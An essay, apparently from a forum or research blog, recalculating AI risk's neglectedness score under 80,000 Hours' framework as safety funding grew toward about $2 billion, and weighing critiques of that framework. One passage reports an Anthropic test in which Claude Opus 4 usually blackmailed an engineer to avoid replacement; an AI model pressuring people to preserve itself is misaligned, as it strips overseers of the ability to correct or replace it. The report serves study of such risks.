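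The history of vaccination illustrates how good opportunities run out. Broi quotes Cotton-Barratt, who said in 2016 that mass vaccination had probably been the best way to spend money on global health 15 or 20 years earlier. By his account, the Gates Foundation then paid for much of it, and the best remaining opportunity was less cost-effective.

Exploring a problem nobody has worked on also has value beyond its direct results, because it can reveal better ways to spend money. 80,000 Hours points out that such a problem could easily turn out to be more solvable than people think. Suppose a funder with $100 million can save a life for every $10,000 through a well-known program. The funder could instead spend $1 million studying an unexplored cause, which would save nobody directly, while the same money would save 100 lives through the program. If the study has a 10% chance of finding something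 ten times as effective, spending the remaining $99 million on that would save about 89,000 more lives than the program would. The expected gain is therefore about 8,900 lives, almost 90 times the 100 lives given up to fund the study.

Information from early studies is valuable only if it could change where later money goes, and its value declines quickly after the first few studies. Open Philanthropy, for example, learned from the 2015 grant competition how many good proposals there were. It is much harder to learn whether a grant has reduced the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Early funding for AI safety was therefore a better test of whether researchers could make progress than of whether that progress would reduce the risk.

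A direct test would compare what extra money achieved in causes with large and small budgets. The nearest evidence comes from commercial research. In the simplest economic model, firms keep spending on research until the return on the last dollar is the same everywhere. But the economist Lehr found large differences in research returns between firms, which persisted strongly from year to year. The standard deviation was 45% larger than for returns on capital. If profit-seeking firms leave such gaps, charities probably do too, which supports the belief that a donor can find neglected opportunities. But the spread in returns doesn't by itself show that returns are highest where spending is lowest.

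The result can also depend on how people measure progress, and AI safety has no agreed unit. In chip research, for example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so returns per researcher have fallen steeply when measured in doublings. But each doubling now adds about a million times as many transistors, so returns measured in transistors have risen.

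### Would partial progress on AI safety help?

*Against neglectedness* gives "friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are safe for humanity, as an example of a problem where almost all the value comes from finishing the work. If any programming error could produce a machine that destroys everything in pursuit of a worthless goal, a program that is 95% right may be no better than one that is 50% right. On this view, solving 1% of the problem doesn't remove 1% of the risk, so Wiblin's solvability estimate has to mean a 1% chance of solving the whole problem.

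The problem may also have several parts that must all be solved. Suppose safety depends on five independent problems, each with a 50% chance of being solved in time. The chance of solving all five is about 3%. Work that raises one of them from 50% to 60% adds about 0.6 percentage points. If the other four already had a 90% chance, the same work would add 6.6 points, over ten times as much. Each researcher who joined would then make the others' work more valuable, and adding just one would help least when nobody else was working on the problem.

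Other people see AI safety as a series of partial improvements. The research agenda behind the 2015 open letter included verification and security, where a better method can prevent some failures but not others. The problems that Karnofsky cited in 2016 were also separate enough for different groups to work on. If there are many kinds of dangerous systems and they fail in many ways, the usual argument for neglected fields applies, because each method removes part of the risk and researchers can start with the most useful ones.

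That argument can still hold for an all-or-nothing problem, because nobody knows how much work is enough. Someone who thinks a solution could cost anywhere from $10 million to $10 billion should expect diminishing returns, as in the last row of the table of beliefs. The criterion fails for someone with more definite opinions. MIRI's staff saw no promising way to attack the core problem, and if they were right, small increases in spending at that time would have left the total far below any threshold.

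Unlike the vaccine, AI safety has a deadline, because a solution that arrives after a catastrophe is useless. Suppose the work needs $1 billion within 20 years. If spending stays at $10 million a year, the field will fall far short, but if it grows from that level by 20% a year, the total will be nearly twice what is needed. One more donation wouldn't change either outcome. An extra dollar matters only if the total would otherwise end up just short, though when nobody knows the threshold, each dollar slightly raises the chance of reaching it.

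A reader of *A cause can be too neglected* placed AI research at the far left of the S-shaped curve, arguing that nobody was yet building anything like a dangerous AI and that safety papers only informed more papers. This worry was reasonable when the post appeared in 2020 and stronger in 2015, but it is weaker now that researchers can test their methods on very capable systems. Even in 2015, though, writing those papers could train people for later work, and such training was much of what Open Philanthropy hoped to fund.

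The return also depended on the size of the donor. Someone who gave $5,000 to AI safety in 2015 could not pay for the supervisors and research groups that the field lacked. Open Philanthropy had enough money to do so, and the $5.5 million it gave Russell's center at Berkeley went toward this set-up cost. If early returns were increasing, the 8 points for neglectedness overstated what a small donor could do alone, but a funder able to pay for the whole first stage had less reason to discount that score.

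## How has AI risk's score changed as money and people arrived?

On 80,000 Hours' scale, AI risk's neglectedness score has fallen from 8 points to about 3.5 as funding has grown. Philanthropists will probably commit almost $2 billion to AI safety in 2026, nearly 200 times the field's whole budget in 2017. A higher estimate of the danger offsets only about one point of that loss.

### From $10 million to nearly $2 billion

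The next figure after Wiblin's $10 million comes from Benjamin Hilton's 2022 profile of AI risk for 80,000 Hours. Hilton estimated that about $50 million went toward reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, and that around 300 people worked on them directly. The headcount left out people who were still training for the field or only wrote about it. Hilton's 90% confidence interval ran from about 100 people to about 1,500 because the count depended on a judgment about which research was safety research.

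An earlier summary, which 80,000 Hours quoted in its reply to OmariZi, put funding at around $100 million a year. This figure is probably higher than Hilton's because it covered all technical and policy work on AI's long-run influence, while Hilton counted only work on the worst risks. The difference between the two figures changes the score by 0.6 points.

Funding has since grown much faster, mostly because of one funder. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). One grant of $160 million, for a new research organization called Resolution, is 16 times the field's 2017 budget. In 2015, the same funder held back for months because Elon Musk's $10 million might have met the field's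 needs. It recently approved $10 million for an institute to involve top mathematicians in AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, lists the other large funders too. The amounts it lists add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Year | Money | What the money figure covers | People | Points by money | Points by people |
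|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $10 million | Work intended to reduce AI risk | Under 100 | 8 | 8 |
| 2020–22 | $50 million | Work on the worst risks | 300 | 6.6 | 7 |
| 2025 | $570 million | Philanthropic grants | 1,100 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion | Expected philanthropic grants | A few thousand | 3.5 | About 5 |

The 2026 total probably overstates one year's spending. Some grants cover several years, such as the $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Some money is counted twice, once when a large funder gives it to a smaller one and again when the smaller one passes it on. The total also includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By November 1, the foundation had not published a list of these grants, and its program also covers cyber defense and AI's effects on young people. But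 even if the true total were half as large, the score would rise by only 0.6 points.

Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants at $409 million, while Coefficient Giving reports $351 million. Manifund added up two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks generally, while Coefficient Giving counted three kinds of AI work. Manifund also found large grants missing from the public lists.

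None of these totals includes the safety teams at AI companies, which may employ much of the field. *Have we already lost*, a forum post, claims that by 2026 Anthropic alone employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. If companies employed 1,000 safety researchers at the $300,000 each that AI Impacts assumed in 2017, that would add $300 million a year, though salaries and computing probably cost more now. The totals also leave out government money, such as the UK AI Security Institute's contribution to its fund of over £27 million for alignment research, which companies and philanthropists also support. Neither addition would change the score much, because the total has to triple for the score to fall by one point.

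Headcounts disagree for similar reasons. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found 500 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work at 49 organizations, out of a total of 1,100. 80,000 Hours suggests in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that this is too low, because it covers only groups that call their work "AI safety", and that the true number is a few thousand. The count is also too high in places. One reader pointed out that it included 25 people at the reader's own research center, of whom perhaps a quarter worked on governing very advanced AI.

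### Money that hasn't arrived

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of giving that could follow. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion. The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, or about $112 billion, but the company's filing describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable.

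This money doesn't belong in the 2026 figure. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. It's also undecided how much will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities for causes from global health to animal welfare hope for a share. Anthropic has already promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to place young workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco. The gift closest to AI risk as Open Philanthropy defined it is $40 million for Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards.

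In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) starts from an estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets and asks how much would reach AI safety, given when donors can sell, how quickly they give and which causes they choose. The same steps give a rough estimate for Anthropic. If its three sources hold $250 billion, donors pay out 5% a year and a tenth of that goes to AI safety, the field will get another $1.25 billion a year and AI risk's score will fall by half a point. If AI safety gets half of the payout, the score will fall by 1.3 points.

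The prospect of this money affects what a donation is worth today. In Cotton-Barratt's model of work before a deadline, a dollar now does less good if many more dollars will follow. Coefficient Giving, however, thinks money that organizations receive now is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. The two views are compatible if they apply to different work. Later donors make it less valuable to fund research now that they would have funded anyway, but more valuable to build organizations that can use their money.

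### Does spending on building AI matter?

AI companies raised $211 billion in 2025, up from $114 billion in 2024 (Çelebi, 2026, *Global AI funding hits $211 billion in 2025*). The 2025 total is about 370 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety. Wiblin, Hilton and Todd all compare safety work with the much larger sums spent on making AI more capable.

The neglectedness score depends only on what people spend on solving the problem. If investors doubled their spending on building AI and nothing else changed, the best unfunded safety project would be as good as before. The extra investment could still affect the other two factors. It may make a catastrophe more likely, which raises importance, and bring it closer, which leaves less time for research and lowers solvability.

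Some of the investment also pays for work that helps safety indirectly. If 1% of the $211 billion went to work as useful for safety, per dollar, as the average philanthropic grant, it would be worth $2.1 billion, nearly four times the philanthropic total for 2025. Spending on building AI can therefore make safety less neglected than it looks.

### The new score

80,000 Hours' later profiles rate AI risk in words, so we calculated the 2026 scores in this section ourselves using its rubric. Hilton put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at around 10%, which scores 16 for scale, one point more than in 2017. For solvability, 80,000 Hours quoted OmariZi a summary that still included Wiblin's guess that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%, which scores 4.

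| Cause | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk, 2017 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 27 |
| AI risk, 2026 | 16 | 3.5 | 4 | 23.5 |
| Pandemics | 15 to 16 | 4 | 4 or more | 23 or more |
| Factory farming | 10 to 12 | 4.8 | About 4 | 19 to 21 |
| Global health | 13 | 0 | 6 to 8 | 19 to 21 |
| AI risk, 2026, counting only people alive today | 12 to 13 | 3.5 | 4 | 19.5 to 20.5 |

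AI risk still leads global health, but by 2.5 to 4.5 points instead of 6 to 8. By these scores, an extra dollar for AI risk is roughly 20 to 180 times as valuable as one for global health, down from at least a thousand times. Todd recently guessed that working on AI risk is plausibly 100 times as impactful as working on one of the best global health programs. His guess falls within the new range, though it isn't quite the same comparison.

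Pandemics have caught up with AI risk's score. Philanthropists spend about $1 billion a year on preventing pandemics, according to Todd, so by philanthropic money alone pandemics are now more neglected than AI risk. Coefficient Giving nevertheless expects to commit over $1 billion to AI in 2026, compared with the roughly $150 million it had given to biosecurity by September. The scores alone don't justify such a large difference in funding. Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying because transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and the rubric doesn't measure that urgency.

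Factory farming is also now more neglected than AI risk. Todd estimates that philanthropists spend about $400 million a year fighting it, less than a quarter of the AI total. AI risk still ranks higher only because of its scale, so a donor who rejects 80,000 Hours' view of the long-term future has little reason to rank it first.

AI risk's score has changed most for people who count only the present generation. In 2017, AI risk scored two to five points higher than global health on that view, and the whole lead came from neglectedness. Now the two score about the same. But this calculation spreads the benefit over a century. Someone who expects the danger within ten years should spread it over ten years, which adds two points and puts AI risk ahead again.

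The 10% estimate is very uncertain. Hilton noted that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others well above 50%, a difference of at least four points in the scale score. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that 80,000 Hours describes, AI specialists gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while people with strong forecasting records gave 0.38%. Those estimates give scale scores of about 15 and 13. Both groups answered before the rapid progress of the past four years, which 80,000 Hours thinks would raise their estimates.

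### Could importance or solvability make up the loss?

A higher estimate of the risk can't restore 4.5 points on its own. Those points represent a factor of 185, and raising Wiblin's 3.2% estimate to 100% would multiply it by only about 31, which adds about three points. Placing more value on future generations would raise the score further, but it would also raise the scores of other existential risks.

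A higher solvability score would have to make up the remaining points. With the risk at 10%, AI risk could keep its 27 points at $100 million a year if doubling the effort solved about 3% of the problem instead of 1%. At $1 billion, doubling the effort would have to solve 32%, and at $1.85 billion, 58%.

Support for a figure anywhere near that high is hard to find. Todd considers the current methods of aligning and controlling AI clearly imperfect and expects the problem to get harder as models get smarter, though people in the field disagree a lot about how hard. He describes an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmailing an engineer to avoid being replaced, despite extensive training in honesty and in not harming people. Todd adds that progress is much harder to recognize here than in global health or factory farming, so a track record can't determine the solvability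 score.

Still, Todd sees many concrete research projects that seem likely to help at least a bit. One example is interpretability, the study of how AI models work on the inside, which might eventually reveal when a model is lying or what goals it has. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has helped turn it into a thriving field by mentoring less experienced researchers. Todd doesn't expect any of these projects to solve the whole problem, but he thinks many small improvements together could reduce the risks a lot. That makes it easier to believe that doubling the effort would remove 1% of the risk, or even several percent, but it falls far short of showing that doubling would remove half.

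AI risk may have lost less than 4.5 points if returns diminish more slowly than 80,000 Hours assumes. Under the square-root law, which seemed to fit some scientific disciplines in their early years, a 185-fold increase in funding cuts the value of the next dollar by a factor of only about 14, or 2.3 points. But if doubling the effort would have solved 1% of the problem in 2017, this law implies that doubling it now would solve about 14%, which seems optimistic for a field that relies on many small improvements.

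Work by company safety teams, by contrast, lowers the solvability score. If they do half of the useful work, doubling the philanthropic half raises the total by only 50%. If returns are logarithmic, that produces a little under 60% of the progress that doubling all the work would, so the score falls by about half a point.

### Still neglected, or only short of people?

80,000 Hours still calls AI risks severely neglected compared with many other problems. It notes that a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, about as many people as work on the most important risks from AI worldwide. The World Health Organization has over 8,000.

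80,000 Hours also argues that far fewer people work on AI risk than its scale warrants. That claim combines neglectedness with importance, so anyone who uses it to raise the neglectedness score counts importance twice. It can still be a fair conclusion from the total score, because a field can become far more crowded and still have too little money. On the 2026 scores, AI spending would have to grow about 20- to 180-fold, to between $33 billion and $330 billion a year, before an extra dollar did no more good there than in global health.

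Some grantmakers say money is no longer the main constraint. Coefficient Giving reports that a lack of staff time mostly limits its work, and that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post recruiting for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. If the job isn't filled, the money usually stays in an account for another year.

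A reader found this hard to believe and named five organizations that could use an extra $10 million. The reader also asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do what the Survival and Flourishing Fund does. That fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, hires temporary evaluators who move millions of dollars after a month or two of work. The post's author replied that new staff would spend much of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than judging applications. On the five organizations, the author said that some groups want money from other sources, some could spend more but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and some are waiting for a grantmaker to have time for them.

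Another donor who can assess a good group while it waits in the queue may achieve more than the 3.5 points suggest. Small projects also still go unfunded. A 2026 grant round hosted by Manifund drew 581 applications, and its reviewers endorsed 91, but the $1 million available paid for only 33.

Donors with no ties to AI companies may be especially useful. Astralis, a European foundation that is looking into funding oversight of AI companies, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving says that by default it donates its stakes in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. If most of the new money comes from Anthropic's founders and staff, independent money will remain scarcer than one would expect from the totals.

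The staff column is the better guide for someone choosing a career, although 80,000 Hours' rule is to use whichever column gives the lowest score (here, money). Money has grown about 185-fold since 2017 and the workforce perhaps 30-fold, so the score has fallen 4.5 points by money but about three by headcount. A capable researcher or manager has therefore lost less of the early advantage than a donor has.

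### Less crowded problems within AI

As more people have come to work on AI safety, some have begun looking for the next neglected problem. Todd estimates that about 1,000 people research how to align and control AI systems, but only tens focus directly on preventing people from using AI to concentrate power. A company or government with a six-month lead in AI might turn it into an overwhelming one, and a ruler with an army of machines would no longer need soldiers' loyalty. Only a handful of people work on how to treat digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious. Todd asks whether such topics could be what AI safety was in 2015, and thinks the right person might do even more good by helping to start one of these fields.

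By headcount, alignment and control research scores 6 points for neglectedness. A field of 30 people scores 9 and a field of five scores 10.6. One more person working on power concentration would therefore do as much good as one more alignment researcher, even if power concentration's importance multiplied by its solvability were only a thirtieth of alignment's.

Money may be less scarce than people here, too. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation that plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, includes the welfare of AI systems among its interests, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has had a private fund for digital minds. Like other very new fields, these have few experienced people to learn from and little agreement on what would help. Todd knows of no convincing proposal for preventing "gradual disempowerment", in which economic competition pushes people aside even though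 every AI system does what its users intend. Open Philanthropy faced the same difficulty in 2015, when it couldn't tell whether an almost empty field was an opportunity or a sign that nobody knew what to do.

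## Would direct estimates of cost-effectiveness rank causes better?

The three ratings are a proxy for how much good the next dollar does. John Halstead, Michael Plant and Michael Dickens have each argued that donors should estimate this directly when they can. Their advice works well for health programs with measured results, but it makes less difference for AI risk, where a direct estimate relies on much the same guess as the solvability score.

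### Halstead's repair

Halstead, then a researcher at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, thinks the trouble starts with the definition of tractability. People often use the word informally to mean how much of a problem a given sum would solve. Someone who knows that, and the value of solving the whole problem, can multiply the two to find what the sum would achieve without knowing total spending. 80,000 Hours instead defines tractability in terms of doubling the effort, which makes all three factors necessary. But anyone who knows all three can already work out what another $1 million would achieve, so Halstead asks why they would rate the factors separately.

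The 2017 scores for AI risk show what he means. Wiblin guessed that doubling a budget of $10 million would remove 1% of the risk. This is already a direct estimate, because doubling the budget means adding another $10 million.

One reader replied that it was hard to estimate how much of the AI safety problem another $100 would solve, but a little easier to estimate the effect of doubling the spending. Someone else answered that both methods require a rough idea of how much money it would take to solve AI safety. That seems right, but the framework has an advantage when budgets change. A person who had guessed only what $10 million would do in 2017 would have no rule for revising the guess now that the field receives about 185 times as much. The assumption of logarithmic returns provides a rule, though the assumption may be wrong.

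Halstead's corrected version defines tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra dollar and treats neglectedness as one of several things that affect it. A donor first ranks problems by the ratio of their importance to the money they receive. Next, assuming the problems are equally neglected, the donor considers everything else that makes progress easy or hard, such as political opposition, commercial incentives and the need for coordination. The donor then judges whether those differences are large enough to overturn the first ranking, which produces a rough order with no total score.

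This version would still have favored AI risk in 2017. On 80,000 Hours' scale, AI risk scored ten points higher than global health on importance and neglectedness combined, which is a factor of 100,000. To rank global health higher, a donor would have had to believe that progress on AI risk was 100,000 times harder.

Plant objected that the first step depends on where people draw the boundaries of a problem. Suppose that helping any poor person is equally cost-effective, and that one poor person gets no aid. If "helping this person" counts as a problem, its ratio of importance to spending is infinite, although helping this person does no more good per dollar than helping any other poor person. Halstead called this an edge case and thought comparing malaria with diabetes in this way could still be useful.

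In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (2022), MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder suggest replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which is the progress made by the next dollar divided by the average progress per dollar over the whole problem. Suppose that ending a disease would cost $10 billion. If the next dollar would do five times as much as the average one, leverage is 5, even if the field already receives a lot of money. If returns are constant, leverage is always 1. Leverage measures what donors hope to learn from neglectedness, but calculating it requires knowing what a complete solution would cost, which nobody knows for AI risk.

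The three factors in the report's title help to estimate importance, so they supplement the importance, neglectedness and tractability framework. They are how much value a state of affairs has at any one time, how long it lasts, and how far it depends on a particular action.

### Are there causes apart from interventions?

In 2016 Dickens made the more practical complaint that the three factors describe problems, while donors usually pay for specific solutions, such as deworming treatments or a campaign for an immigration bill. Dickens thought that the framework was useful for a first look at a cause, but that donors should drop it once they know enough to estimate what a particular intervention would do.

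Dickens proposes starting with what an intervention has achieved so far, adjusting for the strength of the evidence, and then judging whether new money will do as much as earlier money did. He used a loose version of this method when he gave to Raising for Effective Giving, which raises money for other charities, because he could look up how much it had raised in earlier years. A new institute for studying AI risk would have no past results to start from.

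In a chapter of his doctoral thesis, Plant went further and asked whether anyone can rate a cause without rating the interventions in it. He thinks this is possible only when something is true of every solution, such as that none of them can work, that other people will solve the problem anyway, or that the problem is so small that solving it hardly matters. A donor can rule out such causes quickly, as a traveler can rule out a whole country because it is too expensive.

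To compare the causes that remain, a donor needs to estimate how solvable each one is, and Plant suggests that this estimate can only come from thinking about particular solutions. The donor would choose the best of these, so comparing causes means comparing the best known solution to each problem. Saying that poverty is a higher priority than climate change then means that the best known ways of reducing poverty do more good per dollar than the best known ways of limiting climate change.

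A cause can therefore get a low rating because nobody has thought hard enough about it. People then stop looking for solutions and may miss a good one. Plant suspected this had happened to mental health. He recommended ruling out the hopeless causes, making a quick estimate for the best solutions to each of the others, and then doing explicit calculations.

Open Philanthropy's early work on AI fits his description fairly well. Karnofsky became more optimistic about tractability after learning of specific technical problems that researchers could start on, and his staff learned more about the field from the 2015 grant competition than they had from knowing the field's total budget.

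### Superb interventions in a crowded cause

Global health is a good test because it gets no points for neglectedness, yet some of its interventions are very cost-effective. In the data that 80,000 Hours cites on health treatments, the best were about ten times as cost-effective as the mean and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. Errors in the original analysis overstated the top result, but after researchers corrected them, the best treatments were still far more cost-effective than the average.

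A donor who can tell which treatments are best can do better than the average treatment. Coefficient Giving usually won't make a grant in global health unless it expects to buy a year of healthy life for roughly every $50, according to its *Cost-Effectiveness*. The table compares this with the costs implied by 80,000 Hours' rubric and the scores for each cause. The figures for AI risk depend on the rubric's exchange rate between extinction and years of healthy life, and on Wiblin's guess of 1%.

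| Use of the money | Approximate cost of a year of healthy life |
|---|---|
| Doubling all health spending in poor countries | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| A health grant that just meets the $50 standard | $50 |
| AI risk, 2017 scores | $0.30 |
| AI risk, 2026 scores | $19 |

In 2017, AI risk came out about 150 times ahead of even a carefully chosen health grant, so a direct comparison would have produced the same ranking as the points. In the 2026 scores, AI risk is still at least 20 times ahead of global health as a whole, but less than three times ahead of a grant at the $50 standard. A threefold error in any of the guesses would be enough to reverse that order.

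The comparison puts AI risk at a disadvantage because it sets a selected health grant against typical spending on AI safety. If a donor could pick AI grants ten times as good as the typical one, AI risk would be well ahead again. Some AI grants are probably that much better, but grantmakers have to identify them by judgment, without the kind of trials that show health researchers which treatments work best.

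80,000 Hours draws a different lesson from global health, that the best opportunities in a crowded cause don't last. Its *How to choose which world problem to focus on* cites an estimate that expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money, whereas the cheapest programs now available to individual donors cost around $3,000 per life. So crowding made the next donation about a tenth as valuable. But $3,000 is still about 0.3% of what rich countries often pay to save a life, and a donor who rejected global health because it was crowded would have missed both opportunities.

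### Dangers with no track record

80,000 Hours agrees that direct comparison is sensible when the data exist, but it designed its framework for work where data are usually lacking. In its career guide, it says that people who insisted on rigorous evidence would have to give up research and advocacy, although these have historically been some of the most powerful ways to do good.

Halstead's examples show that direct estimates can go further than this suggests. In one, the economist Lant Pritchett compared a well-tested antipoverty program with research on economic growth. The program produced about $1,720 of benefits for every $1,000 spent. Pritchett supposed that employing every economist in the world for 50 years had cost $300 billion, and that China's change of economic strategy had added $14 trillion to its output. If economists had raised the chance of that change by only four percentage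 points, their work would have been worth $560 billion, or about $1,870 per $1,000 spent. Pritchett didn't need to know how neglected growth research was or how large the "problem" of growth is.

Nobody measured the four percentage points, but the calculation shows how much influence economists would have needed. The same method works for AI risk. At $50 per year of healthy life, the $1.85 billion expected for AI safety in 2026 would buy 37 million years through health grants. In 80,000 Hours' rubric, removing a 10% risk of extinction is worth 10 billion years of healthy life annually, so doubling the AI budget would have to remove about 0.4% of that risk to do as much good as the health grants. Donors who accept that valuation can argue about whether the true figure is above or below 0.4%, which is easier than agreeing on the figure.

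Halstead also used a chain of comparisons to argue for work on AI risk. The researcher Jason Matheny had estimated that a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids would do as much good as saving lives for $2.50 each, counting future generations, which is far cheaper than the best health charities. Halstead added that most experts consider work on AI, biosecurity and nuclear security more cost-effective than asteroid defense, and concluded that such work must be better still. The comparison with health charities rests on a calculation, but the comparison between asteroid defense and AI relies on expert opinion about how much can be done about AI, which is the judgment that a solvability score records.

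People are poor at judging which programs work, even when the answers are known. 80,000 Hours has a quiz about which social programs worked, and the hundreds of people who tried it did hardly better than chance. One program, Scared Straight, showed young offenders what prison was like and spread to more than 30 American states. Researchers concluded in several studies that it probably increased crime, and one institute estimated that each dollar spent on it did more than $200 of harm. Researchers eventually discovered that mistake through trials, but if an AI safety program backfired, it might be impossible to find out in time.

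So the three factors still involve guesswork, most of it in the solvability score, where a single figure such as 1% can rest on several separate, unstated assumptions. A direct estimate for an AI grant might multiply the chance that the research succeeds, the chance that companies use the result, and the amount of risk it would then remove. Readers could see which of these they disagreed with, but errors would compound. Overestimating each of the three by half would make the answer more than three times too high.

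The better method may depend on how much time is available. One forum user would always prefer a scored checklist to a cost-effectiveness estimate if each took less than five hours, because mistakes in an estimate are more common and do more damage. At 50 hours, the user thought the choice was much less clear. GiveWell Labs' shallow investigations fell between these, at about 20 hours each. Even GiveWell (2017), which has years of data on its main programs, treats cost-effectiveness as its most important consideration but not its only one, because the estimates have many limitations.

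### One standard for every grant

In her 2024 account of Open Philanthropy's work on global health and wellbeing, Emily Oehlsen reserves the three criteria for areas where estimating cost-effectiveness directly is too hard or too prone to error. A neglected cause gets no credit just for being neglected, because the criteria are not separate aims.

Open Philanthropy's staff tried to divide money among causes so that the last dollar spent in each did equal good. Suppose the least cost-effective grant in a malaria program buys a year of healthy life for $40, and the least cost-effective grant in an air-pollution program buys one for $80. Moving $1 million from air pollution to malaria would gain 25,000 years of healthy life and lose only 12,500. The funder keeps moving money until the least cost-effective grants in both programs buy a year of healthy life for the same amount.

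This requires a common unit for health and income. Open Philanthropy's unit was the benefit of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It assumed that a 1% raise is worth the same to everybody, so a dollar given to someone who earns $500 a year is worth 100 units. It valued a year of healthy life at 100,000 units, based on studies of how much income people would give up for better health. The minimum for a grant was 1,000 units per dollar in 2021 and is now about 2,000, which is equivalent to a year of healthy life for every $50.

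The staff can't apply this standard to a field in which they don't yet know of anything to fund, so Oehlsen uses the three criteria there. Her main example is lead exposure, which caused the loss of 22 million years of healthy life in 2019, by one international estimate. Philanthropists were spending about 45 cents for each of those years, far less than for malaria or tuberculosis. Halstead recommends starting with this ratio, but Oehlsen notes that it doesn't measure tractability.

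For tractability, she looked at what had already worked. Action against lead in turmeric in Bangladesh had cut the share of contaminated samples from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021, and campaigners had persuaded the governments of Malawi and Pakistan to act on lead paint. This evidence justified entering the cause, but it didn't show which grants to make. Oehlsen warned that the staff knew little about how much each source contributes to the lead in people's blood, so they might spend money on the wrong sources.

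Coefficient Giving describes a later grant of $350,000 to develop a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. The project would work only if the scanner passed regulators' tests, regulators in badly affected countries used it, and paint makers removed the lead as a result. The staff guessed a probability for each step and concluded that the project would cut the world's lead burden by 0.16%, saving about 23,000 years of healthy life. That comes to about 6,500 units per dollar, so the grant would still meet the standard if the staff had overestimated its benefits threefold. The calculation uses the size of the problem and the share that the project would solve. It leaves out the total already spent on lead, although the staff had used neglectedness to find the cause.

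Oehlsen's common standard doesn't cover AI risk or farm animal welfare. Coefficient Giving divides its money among several broad approaches to doing good, each based on a different worldview, and doesn't expect a single calculation to determine how much each should get. It can therefore use direct estimates to help choose between lead exposure and malaria, but not between malaria and AI risk.

### How the criteria have changed in use

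Coefficient Giving now places significantly more weight on importance than it did ten years ago, and somewhat less on tractability, because a cause that looks hopeless in its second year may not in its fifth. Its example is the movement to allow more housing in expensive American cities, which it supported early. Its staff had rated the tractability of land use reform as "highly uncertain" in an old spreadsheet of policy causes, but the movement has since won major changes in New York and California. One success picked after the fact is weak evidence for the new weighting, since other causes that looked hopeless may have stayed that way, but it shows that early tractability ratings can be badly wrong.

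Tractability was always AI risk's weakest rating, so giving it less weight favors AI risk. Coefficient Giving is also willing to fund crowded causes, where it thinks specialists can still find good opportunities, and this makes it easier to keep funding AI safety as the field becomes more crowded.

80,000 Hours has stopped publishing points. A staff member explained on the EA Forum that the underlying estimates hadn't really been driving the organization's views and that the numbers gave a misleading impression of precision. That staff member decided the order of the list without a vote or formula, starting from the previous list and surveying colleagues and outside advisers. If the estimates had little influence, AI risk's 27 points in 2017 may have reflected a judgment that people had already reached by other means.

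80,000 Hours still describes its comparisons mainly in terms of the three factors. It also asks how the world's resources would ideally be divided, and which problems are furthest from getting their share. This approach agrees with the formula only if the gap is measured proportionally. Under logarithmic returns, a problem that gets $1 million and should get $10 million is a better choice than one that gets $50 million and should get $100 million, even though the second has a larger gap in dollars.

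80,000 Hours also allows that returns may increase while fewer than 100 people work on an issue. AI safety was about that size when Wiblin gave it 8 points for neglectedness.

Since April 2025, 80,000 Hours has focused on helping people make the arrival of highly capable AI go well. It no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to AI, and it warns that its views on them will become outdated. Plant worried about causes that people stop examining, and that worry now applies to most of the list, because a much better way to improve global health or help farm animals could appear without changing the ranking.
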